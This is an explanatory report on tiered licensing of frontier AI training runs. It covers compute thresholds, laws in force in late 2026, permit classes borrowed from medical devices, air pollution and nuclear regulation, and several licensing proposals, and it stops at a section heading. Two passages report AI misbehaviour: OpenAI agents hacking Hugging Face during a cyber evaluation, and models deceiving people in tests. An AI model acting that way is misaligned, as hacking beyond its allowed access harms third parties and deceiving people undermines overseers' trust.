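# Tiered licensing of frontier AI training runs: classes, dates and legacy systems

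## What a training licence is and what the law requires today

A training licence is official permission that an AI developer must hold before starting or continuing a training run, the long computation that produces a model from data. Licensing proposals concern frontier AI, a loose term for the most capable current general-purpose models. In a tiered scheme, the regulator sorts runs into classes (or tiers), usually by how much computing they use, and requires more of developers in the higher classes.

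No jurisdiction appears to license training runs as of December 2026. The European Union, California, New York, Illinois and China have all enacted rules that affect advanced models. Those rules require developers to assess, publish, report or file, but not to get approval before training begins. Journalists and politicians often call all of these duties "licensing".

### Licence, approval, registration, disclosure

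A licence is permission that someone must get before starting an activity, which is unlawful without it. For example, someone building a house usually needs a permit before digging the foundations, and building without a required permit is illegal even if the house is sound.

Approval before deployment also depends on an official's decision, but that decision comes later. In many cities, the same builder can finish the house but can't let anybody move in until an inspector issues a certificate of occupancy. Under the AI equivalent, a developer can train any model it likes but needs clearance before releasing it.

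Registration is weaker than licensing. An AI developer under a registration duty must tell the regulator about a training run or system but does not need permission to proceed. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information. For example, a biscuit maker must print the ingredients on the packet and is responsible for the accuracy of the list, but no official approves the recipe.

In practice, a licence applicant must wait until an official approves, while a registrant can go ahead if the official does nothing. The way a law is drafted can blur this difference. The American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026, would require a government review before deployment, but according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would let the developer deploy if the government missed its deadline.

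A regulator can license a training run, a model release or a whole company. The charter scheme described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) would license the company.

### A training run and its stages

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions slightly better. A training run is one planned sequence of these adjustments.

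The main run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or rewards it for successful answers and actions (reinforcement learning). Internal use comes next, when the company's own staff and software work with the model. Release is when the developer gives customers access or publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

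Real projects are less orderly than that. Staff often use an early version of a model while post-training continues, and developers continue post-training after releasing the model to customers. If a statute refers only to "training", it is therefore unclear whether a second round of reinforcement learning on a two-year-old model needs permission.

The stage at which a rule applies also determines which harms it can prevent, and a rule that applies only at release does little about harm that arises in testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites the incident as one reason for new federal bills. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026, in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,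 reasoning and collaboration...", that the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation at the time.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with computing speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes FLOPs as operations per second. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

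One reason for lawmakers to choose compute as the measure is that developers can estimate it before a run starts, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test. This matters particularly for licensing, because a developer that needs permission before training has to know beforehand whether it must apply.

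For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every token, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4.

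Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 63% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act and about 6% of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. With the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold and about 240 trillion to reach California's.

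The rule is an approximation. It leaves out some of the compute needed to relate tokens to one another in long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, engineers count only the active ones. The rule fits reinforcement learning badly because generating the attempts that the developer then rewards also takes compute.

### Three questions that fix a licence's scope

Anyone drafting a training licence has to decide which class a run belongs to, which date determines whether the new rule applies, and which requirements apply to older systems.

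Suppose a legislature requires a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP from 1 January 2028. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would fall below that threshold, but training it on 25 trillion would take 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed it. If the larger run began in November 2027 and ended in March 2028, whether the developer needs a licence would depend on which date the statute uses: the start of the run, its end or the model's release.

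The commencement date is the day the duties begin to apply. The cut-off date separates legacy systems from new ones, and the legislature can set it earlier or later than commencement. A legacy system is one that existed, by the law's own test, before the cut-off date.

If the model counts as legacy, the legislature could exempt it permanently, exempt it for a few years, or waive the licence but require registration and a safety assessment. Exempting legacy systems from new duties, wholly or partly, is called grandfathering. The EU AI Act includes a temporary exemption of this kind. Generative systems already on the EU market had a grace period until 2 December 2026 before their outputs needed machine-readable marks, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). If a developer puts a legacy model through heavy post-training in 2029, somebody must judge whether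 it is still the old model.

### The law as of December 2026

| Law | Status | Trigger | Main duties | Permission needed before training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | In force | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; the European Commission can also designate other models | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No |
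| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
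| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report development activity and safety-test results to the federal government | No |
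| China's interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China | No |

The thresholds in the trigger column have different legal effects. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that under the revoked American order, crossing 10^26 FLOP was both necessary and sufficient for the reporting duty on a general-purpose model. The European threshold is sufficient but not necessary, since the Commission may designate a model trained with less compute based on its capabilities, number of users and other criteria. The European threshold is also ten times lower, so the EU regime covers more models than any of the state laws. CSIS adds that it covers more kinds of risk, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

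Two of these instruments impose duties closer to the start of training than the rest. Executive Order 14110 required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model, so a company could have to report before it had trained anything. The EU Act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it, which can happen before or during a run. Both duties are a form of registration, in which the developer informs the authority and keeps training.

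The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a state portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. Developers register as companies and do not have to register each training run. Penalties under the act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The American state laws otherwise rest on disclosure; AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises their subject matter as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Several proposals for heavier duties failed. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and CSIS finds no such provision in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. Early versions of the New York bill required evaluation by outside experts, but legislators removed the requirement.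 California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Illinois kept a requirement for outside audits, and the first annual audits are due in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a law-firm summary from late November 2026.

China's filing requirement is the hardest to classify. Formally, it applies to services offered to the public, so a company can train a model or use one internally without filing. In practice, officials review the filing before the service opens, which makes it close to an approval before deployment.

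### Does the United States already license frontier models?

On paper, US federal law does not require a licence to train a frontier model. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reported in October that no single comprehensive federal law governs the development or deployment of AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The section that sets up this framework expressly gives no authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the exclusion covers development as well as release. The legal analysis site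 Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it.

What happened next looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, which it said the government had requested, and on 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress states its conclusion in the title of *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center is an advocacy group critical of this administration, but a commentator at another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, had called the arrangement de facto licensing or preapproval as early as June, in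 *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The label is fair for model releases, though it describes pressure on companies rather than a legally enforceable duty. It does not apply to training, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already built the models in question, and none of these measures made either company seek permission before starting its next training run.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised outside audits and internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the entire accord as voluntary.

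Congress could change the law through bills such as the Ban Superintelligence Act and the MONITOR Act, both still pending in early December 2026. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the first would in effect require a federal permit to work on "advanced" AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the second as a licensing regime for release.

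No training licence appears to be in force elsewhere either, judging by recent news. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the British government tabled a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, but this is also only a proposal. India has a new framework with "AI Training" in its name, but *MeitY Introduces Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture (DEPA) For AI Training* (Lexplosion Solutions, 2026) describes rules for sharing data with developers, not a permit to train. English-language reporting on other countries is thin, so one of them could have a licensing rule that has drawn little notice abroad.

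## How other industries sort activities into permit classes

No country appears to license AI training, so evidence on how permit classes work has to come from industries that have used them for decades. Three American systems cover most of the choices a designer faces. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by their purpose and how much harm they could do. Air regulators sort factories and power plants by how much pollution they could emit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts reactors and radioactive devices first by purpose, then by power or the amount of radioactive material inside.

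### Medical devices: intended use and risk

FDA puts each type of medical device into Class I, II or III. According to FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, the class depends on the device's risks and on the controls needed for reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The risk depends heavily on intended use, meaning the purpose the manufacturer claims for the device. For example, FDA does little to regulate a watch that counts steps, but if the maker adds software and claims that it detects an irregular heartbeat, that software is a medical device.

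Medical device manufacturers in every class face general controls, which include registering the factory, listing the device with FDA, labelling it properly and following good manufacturing practice, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* explains. Most Class I types need no review before sale, according to DiMe's *FDA Classification Overview for Digital Health Products*. Class II adds special controls, requirements written for one type of device, such as a performance standard. It usually also requires a filing called a 510(k), or "premarket notification". Despite that name, the manufacturer has to wait for FDA's clearance, so the filing works as an approval rather than a registration.

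The manufacturer of a Class III medical device needs premarket approval (PMA), for which it must show that its own device is safe and effective. This almost always requires clinical data, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Medical Device Classification*.

| Class | Examples | Usual route to market | Standard fee | Small-business fee | FDA's review goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Bandages, tongue depressors | No review for most types | No application fee if exempt | No application fee if exempt | None if exempt |
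| II | Infusion pumps, pregnancy tests | 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days |
| I or II, for a new type of device | Smartwatch heart-rhythm app | De Novo request | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days |
| III | Heart valves | PMA | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days |

The fees come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027. Most factories also pay $13,785 a year to register, whatever the class of their products. The review goals come from RAPath's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*, an unofficial guide. Its fee figures for 2026 are well below FDA's, so its time figures may also be unreliable. An application can also take longer than the goal because FDA doesn't count the time the applicant spends answering questions.

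Estimates of the share of devices in each class vary. MedDeviceGuide puts about 47% of device types in Class I, 43% in Class II and 10% in Class III. DiMe gives 35% for Class I and 53% for Class II, which leaves at most 12% for Class III. The two guides differ on which of the lower classes is larger, but both imply that only about one type in ten gets the full review.

#### The De Novo route

A type of device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976, when the current law took effect, automatically starts in Class III, the strictest class, however low its risk. A manufacturer can avoid this by showing that its product closely resembles one already on sale. Otherwise, the device stays in Class III until somebody makes the case for a lower class, so FDA doesn't have to predict every invention.

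A manufacturer files a De Novo request to argue that its new device poses low or moderate risk and that general or special controls can manage that risk. If FDA agrees, it creates a new Class I or Class II type, and competitors with similar products can then use the cheaper route. FDA did this in 2018 for the electrocardiogram app on the Apple Watch.

In the De Novo process, the first company pays a fee of $191,020 at current rates and has to work out the special controls with FDA. A later competitor normally pays $28,653 and follows those controls. The De Novo fee is still less than a third of the fee for a PMA.

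#### Changing a class, and a class that was too low

FDA can move a device type to another class on its own initiative or in response to a petition from a manufacturer or importer. Either way, it must find that the new class's controls are sufficient to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. FDA may seek public input before formally proposing any change, as it did in December 2025 when it asked which device accessories might belong in Class I, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*.

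Surgical mesh shows what can happen when a product is put in too low a class. From 2002, FDA cleared mesh as a Class II device for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina. Reports of severe pain, repeat operations and mesh wearing through tissue followed. FDA moved this use of mesh to Class III in January 2016. In April 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for this use because they had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

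Surgeons therefore implanted the product for about 14 years without the evidence that a PMA would have required. The cost of the mistake is harder to estimate. Tens of thousands of women sued, but many of the lawsuits concerned mesh slings for incontinence, which FDA left in Class II, so misclassification can't account for the whole legal bill.

### Air permits: potential size

The federal New Source Review programme requires a company to get a permit before it builds or expands a polluting plant. The permit's requirements depend on whether the plant is a major or a minor source. In an area with clean air, the owner of a major source must install the best available pollution controls and model the plant's effect on air quality. Minor sources go through a simpler review, and very small ones may need no permit.

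The threshold between permit classes is set in tons of pollutant a year. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, put it at 100 tons of any regulated pollutant for a list of industries that includes large fossil-fuel power plants, and at 250 tons for most other industries. It is lower where the air is already bad, falling to 10 tons for smog-forming pollutants in the worst areas.

What counts is the plant's potential to emit and not the owner's forecast. The regulation, which J. J. Keller Compliance Network reprints, defines this as the maximum a source could emit under its physical and operational design. Take a boiler at one of the listed plants that emits 30 pounds of a pollutant per hour. Running all year, it would emit

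30 pounds × 8,760 hours = 262,800 pounds, or about 131 tons

The owner may plan to run the boiler for only 4,000 hours, which would produce 60 tons. The plant is still a major source because the owner is free to run the boiler for the rest of the year.

#### Synthetic minor sources

The owner can get out of the major class by accepting a legal limit. If the permit caps the boiler at 6,000 hours, its potential to emit falls to 90 tons and the plant becomes a "synthetic minor" source. A plant that could not reach the line even at full capacity is a "true minor" source, which EPA's *True Minor Source and Synthetic Minor Source Permits* defines as one that needs no enforceable restriction to stay below the line. (EPA is the Environmental Protection Agency.)

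A federal court held in *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific* (1987) that caps on operating hours or production reduce a plant's potential to emit, but that a promise alone to stay under a yearly tonnage does not. An inspector can check a log of operating hours on any day of the year, but can't check a yearly total until the year is nearly over and the plant has already released the pollution.

Another rule applies when an owner accepts a limit to get a permit quickly and later asks to have the limit lifted. If relaxing the limit would make the plant a major source, the owner must meet the requirements for a major source as though construction had not yet begun, so accepting the limit can be worthwhile only for an owner who intends to keep it.

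The owner does the calculation, and the permitting authority, usually a state or local agency, decides whether to accept it. On tribal land, the authority may be EPA. An application for synthetic minor status there requires public participation, and EPA's rules give the authority up to a year from a complete application to decide. A synthetic minor permit is therefore less demanding than a major one, but approval is not automatic.

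#### When the line does not fit the pollutant

Thresholds of 100 and 250 tons separate large industrial plants from small ones fairly well for sulphur dioxide, but badly for carbon dioxide, because a large building with an ordinary boiler can emit hundreds of tons of it. In 2009, as EPA prepared to regulate greenhouse gases, it faced having to treat such buildings as major sources. The agency warned in a proposed rule that state authorities "would be paralyzed by permit applications". It proposed a threshold of 25,000 tons for greenhouse gases for the first six years.

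In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court repeated EPA's estimates of what would have happened under the old thresholds. Applications for construction permits would have risen from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of sources needing an operating permit from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. EPA avoided this increase, so the figures are only forecasts, and EPA had a reason to make them high. But even a tenth of the increase would have overwhelmed the permitting system.

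The Court ruled against EPA, holding that greenhouse gases alone could not make a plant a major source and that the agency had no power to rewrite numbers Congress had put in the statute.

### Nuclear licences: purpose and quantity

Under the US nuclear regulation in the eCFR, nobody may possess or use byproduct material without a specific or general licence. Byproduct material is, roughly, material that nuclear processes create or make radioactive. People who have small exempt quantities, such as the material in a household smoke detector, don't need a licence.

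A regulator issues a specific licence to a named applicant, such as a hospital or company, after the applicant has answered its questions. The licence sets out what the holder may do, where, and under whose supervision, and many later changes need an amendment. NRC (2026) reports about 2,700 active specific licences of its own for radioactive materials. Forty states that run their own programmes by agreement with NRC regulate about 20,000 more materials licensees.

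A general licence needs no application. The NRC grants it by regulation to anyone who acquires a qualifying device, and calls it "a de facto license based on the possession" of that device. It covers luminous exit signs and many gauges that measure the liquid level in tanks.

The arrangement works because the regulator has already checked the device. NRC's *General License Uses of Nuclear Materials* explains that the distributor needs a specific licence, which the regulator grants only after reviewing the device's safety features and instructions. The radioactive material is sealed inside a shield, so the user needs no radiation training but does have duties, such as keeping the labels in place. According to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About General Licenses*, a user disposing of a device must normally transfer it to a specific licensee, such as the manufacturer or a licensed waste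 broker.

Quantity then adds a further step. Some general licensees must register with NRC if a device contains at least 10 millicuries of caesium-137 or 1 millicurie of cobalt-60. (A millicurie measures how fast material decays. The figures differ because a given amount of one isotope can do more harm than the same amount of another.)

#### Moving activities between tiers

The NRC changes these tiers through rulemaking, with public comment, and is now moving many activities into lower tiers. A May 2025 executive order required it to revise its rules wholesale. One proposal would create a "standard general license" for portable gauges, routine diagnostic medicine and other uses where specific licences have become almost identical. Users would register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the rules.

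NRC explains that a clinic under this licence would no longer submit proof of its staff's training beforehand. Inspectors would verify the training afterwards instead. The agency expects no increase in radiological risk because it considers these uses standardised and low-risk. Nobody can test that prediction until the rule is in use. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed a final rule planned for 31 March 2027.

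The lowest tier needs no licence, and in October 2026 the NRC proposed a rule to change which quantities of radioactive material fall into it. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026), the new figures would come from a table the agency developed to decide which containers need a warning label. The NRC considers that table a better guide to risk than the one it would replace.

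#### Research reactors and power reactors

Every civilian reactor that the NRC regulates needs its own licence, but the law has long treated research reactors separately from commercial power reactors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors* counts 31 operating research and test reactors, mostly at universities, with heat outputs from 0.1 watt to 20 megawatts. A typical power reactor produces 3,000 megawatts, 150 times as much as the largest research or test reactor.

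The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) scales its oversight of research reactors to their power and fuel. It completes its inspection programme every year at reactors of 2 megawatts or more and every two years at smaller ones. NRC's *Operating Nuclear Research and Test Reactors* lists a 6-megawatt reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which falls in the first group, and a 5-watt reactor at Idaho State University, which falls in the second. The emergency planning zone of a research reactor is often just the room that houses it. NRC's *Non-Power Facilities* notes that security depends on the type of fuel as well as the amount of radioactive material, because some fuel is more attractive to thieves.

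A lower class reduces some duties but not others. Even the operator of a 5-watt reactor must pass the NRC's written examination and a hands-on test.

#### A default that was too strict

The best-documented misfit in the nuclear rules erred towards caution. The NRC makes some licensees guarantee money for decommissioning, and the amount depends on a table of isotopes. An isotope missing from the table gets, by default, the strictest value for its kind of radiation. These tiers apply to clean-up funding rather than the licence itself, but the mechanism is the same.

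Germanium-68, which hospitals use to produce gallium-68 for diagnostic scans, was missing from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) list of isotopes that sets decommissioning funding requirements, so a default applied. Under the default, a hospital with more than 1 millicurie had to guarantee $1,125,000 for decommissioning, and one with more than 10 millicuries had to submit a full funding plan. The NRC's medical advisory committee concluded in August 2015 that the rules were preventing or deterring the use of promising scans.

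The NRC granted a limited number of exemptions but did not propose a general fix until May 2026. The proposed rule would raise the quantities of germanium-68 that trigger the funding duties by a factor of 100. If the NRC issues the rule on schedule in March 2027, hospitals will have waited more than eleven years since the committee's report.

### What a training licence can borrow

Air permits are the closest model for a compute threshold, because both rely on a quantity that an applicant can calculate before building anything. For example, a cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the licensing threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a regulator copying the air rules would place the project above it, however little of that capacity the developer said it planned to use.

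The developer could then accept a binding limit of 100 days on the run:

20,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run kept below the licensing threshold by a binding limit would be the equivalent of a synthetic minor source in air permitting. A limit on chips and days would be better than a promise about total FLOP because an inspector could check it while the run was still going, just as a limit on a plant's operating hours is easier to check than a promise about yearly tonnage. A developer that later wanted to extend the run past the threshold should have to meet the full requirements as though the run had not started.

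The comparison is imperfect. A ton of sulphur dioxide is chemically the same in 2026 as it was in 1980, but a FLOP yields more capability as training methods improve, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. The greenhouse-gas case shows the opposite danger, that a threshold can suddenly cover far too much. A legislature that expects the threshold to need changing should expressly let the regulator change it, since EPA tried to do so without that authority and lost in court.

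Following the device rules, AI systems that fit no existing category would start in the top class and have an affordable way to move to a lower one. The germanium-68 case shows why that route has to exist from the beginning. A developer might argue that a large training run on weather data poses little risk. If the regulator agreed, later weather models could use the lower class without repeating the argument. Sharing some of the first applicant's costs would be fairer than copying FDA's arrangement exactly.

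The NRC's general licence is a precedent for reviewing the company that makes a product rather than the thousands that use it. A training licence does the same, since it applies to the developer and not to a dentist who uses a chatbot. But the nuclear version relies on a sealed source that the user can't easily alter. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough skill and computing power can train it further. The approach therefore suits models that stay on the developer's own servers much better than models that anyone can download.

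Some recent nuclear rules also let evidence from an earlier project count towards a later one. In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors draw on earlier government authorisations of demonstration reactors with the same design. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new NRC hearing rules that put applications for previously built designs on a faster track than those for most new commercial reactors. An AI regulator could likewise ask for less evidence when a developer repeats a method it has already used safely at a similar scale.

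How far such evidence applies to a bigger model is uncertain, which weakens all three comparisons. The maker of an infusion pump knows the pump's purpose before applying and can test the finished pump before FDA decides. A reactor's designers can calculate its maximum power before construction begins. The developer of a general-purpose model can often predict its average performance but may discover particular abilities only after training, and users may find more. The developer also can't name one intended use, because the same model may write letters, diagnose software faults and answer chemistry questions.

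A regulator that assigns a class before training can base it on the size of the run, the data and the developer's record, but can only guess at the hazard. A licensing law would do better to treat that class as provisional, require a second decision once the developer has tested the trained model, and let the regulator raise the developer's duties at once. The FDA had the power to move surgical mesh into a higher class, but didn't use it until the product had been on sale for 14 years.

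## What AI licensing proposals would require of each class

Eight proposals published between 2024 and 2026, none of which is law, show the main ways to divide AI development into classes. Five would require some developers to get permission before training a model. The other three would let developers train without permission, and would apply mainly at release or to a company's safety practices.

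### CAIP's four levels of concern

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington research organisation, drafted the most detailed scheme in its *Model Legislation* (2024), which it offers to congressional offices to use in whole or in part. The bill would create a federal agency to sort AI systems into four levels of concern. The blogger thezvi goes through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

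A low-concern system has no duties attached. At first, this level would include anything trained with less than 10^24 FLOP in its final run.

A system trained with at least 10^24 FLOP is of medium concern unless it meets the test for a higher level. The developer must register the run's purpose, location and maximum compute before training starts, and then test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any one of several listed benchmarks, the developer must report the result and stop training, because the system is now of high concern and needs permits.

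A high-concern system has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or is at or very near the frontier. Its developer needs separate, narrow permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. A hardware permit covers one collection of chips, so a company that substantially expands its cluster must apply again. A deployment permit covers one version of a model and one set of users.

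For extremely high-concern systems, the agency would have 12 months from enactment to write a definition and 30 months to write the deployment requirements.

An applicant for a training permit would have to state the most capable system it intends to build, explain why that is safe, and offer a theory of how the model's abilities will develop. It would also need a plan in case the theory proves wrong, which could include halting the run. Three randomly chosen officials would score the application within 60 days. A rejected applicant could go to an appeals board and then to court.

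Developers of specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and image generation, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. This resembles the FDA's reliance on intended use and has a similar weakness. Thezvi argues that a system's underlying capabilities should matter more than its stated purpose. Jules Robins, a reader he quotes, gives the example of a model built to predict supply and demand, which might need a broad understanding of the world to do so well.

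The penalties also give a developer who expects to be turned down a reason not to apply. Training without ever applying for a permit is a misdemeanour punishable by six months to a year in jail, while training after a rejection is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years. The Center for AI Policy later published a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes licensing three activities. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would submit a detailed plan for managing risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down.

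Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A company building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and have to declare what the application is for. Approval would be automatic if the application were substantially similar to an existing one and had no significant upgrade in capability.

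The compute licence would reach far smaller operators than the training licence. A data centre running at exactly 10^17 FLOP per second would take

10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years

to perform enough operations for a run that needs a training licence. At the speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second assumed earlier for one chip, the data centre would contain about 250 chips. The low figure makes it harder to split a large run among many small facilities, but the regulator would have to license many operators that will never host such a run.

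ControlAI would also ban some capabilities in systems of any size, including the ability to improve other AI systems. Read literally, that ban could cover a coding assistant that helps an engineer fix a training program. A version of the proposal that ControlAI wrote for governments in general would let the regulator respond to breaches of these bans by withdrawing licences, deleting systems and pursuing criminal charges against developers.

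### Tiers by capability, and a treaty

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, starts from a system's capabilities, looking at whether it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is highly intelligent in this sense but has little generality, while an early chatbot has generality but little autonomy.

Aguirre numbers his risk tiers from 0 to 4, and the first four follow the number of strong traits:

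- A system with none has no special duties.
- With one, it can face requirements at deployment that depend on its use.
- With two, the developer must register the training run, and needs an approved safety case and independent audits before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.
- With all three, the developer needs approval of its safety and security plan before training and must meet stricter requirements before deployment.

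Tier 4 contains systems that exceed 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation. Aguirre would prohibit these until countries agree to raise the limits.

The tiers are more closely tied to the source of the danger than a compute threshold is, but they are harder to apply before a training run because the developer may be unable to predict whether the model will have strong autonomy.

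The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty with much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP beforehand and accept monitoring, and the inspecting body could refuse to approve a run.

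The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under CAIP's bill, a new run of that size would start at medium concern. It would need no training licence from ControlAI's regulator, but MIRI's treaty would prohibit it. CAIP, ControlAI and MIRI disagree about how much danger exists already, and technical refinements to the thresholds will not settle that disagreement.

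### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (called the Ban Superintelligence Act in some reports) on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause less capable but still advanced AI, and set up a licensing system to follow the pause.

According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The charter would therefore license the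 company, while the deployment approval would cover one system. Submitting a plan would be closer to registration unless the department's rules let it reject the plan.

Press accounts differ on who decides what counts as advanced. Stan cites a figure of 10^25 or more operations from the official section-by-section summary. Wilkins reports that the secretary of the new department would define the term and could adjust the threshold as the technology advances. Both can be right if 10^25 is a starting figure that the secretary may change, which seems the most likely reading.

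The ban's scope also depends on the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Under the summary's definition, a regulator could argue that some models already on sale are illegal. Stan's account of the bill's text matches the press release's narrower definition.

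Roll Call reports a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Current models have already deceived people in tests, so the department would have to decide how much deception makes a system illegal.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the press release calls the "corporate death penalty", and Wilkins reports that employees could be barred from the industry for ten years.

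The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Wilkins described it as gaining support in November, after Democrats won a majority for the next Congress. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could also veto it.

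### Two Senate bills that apply at deployment

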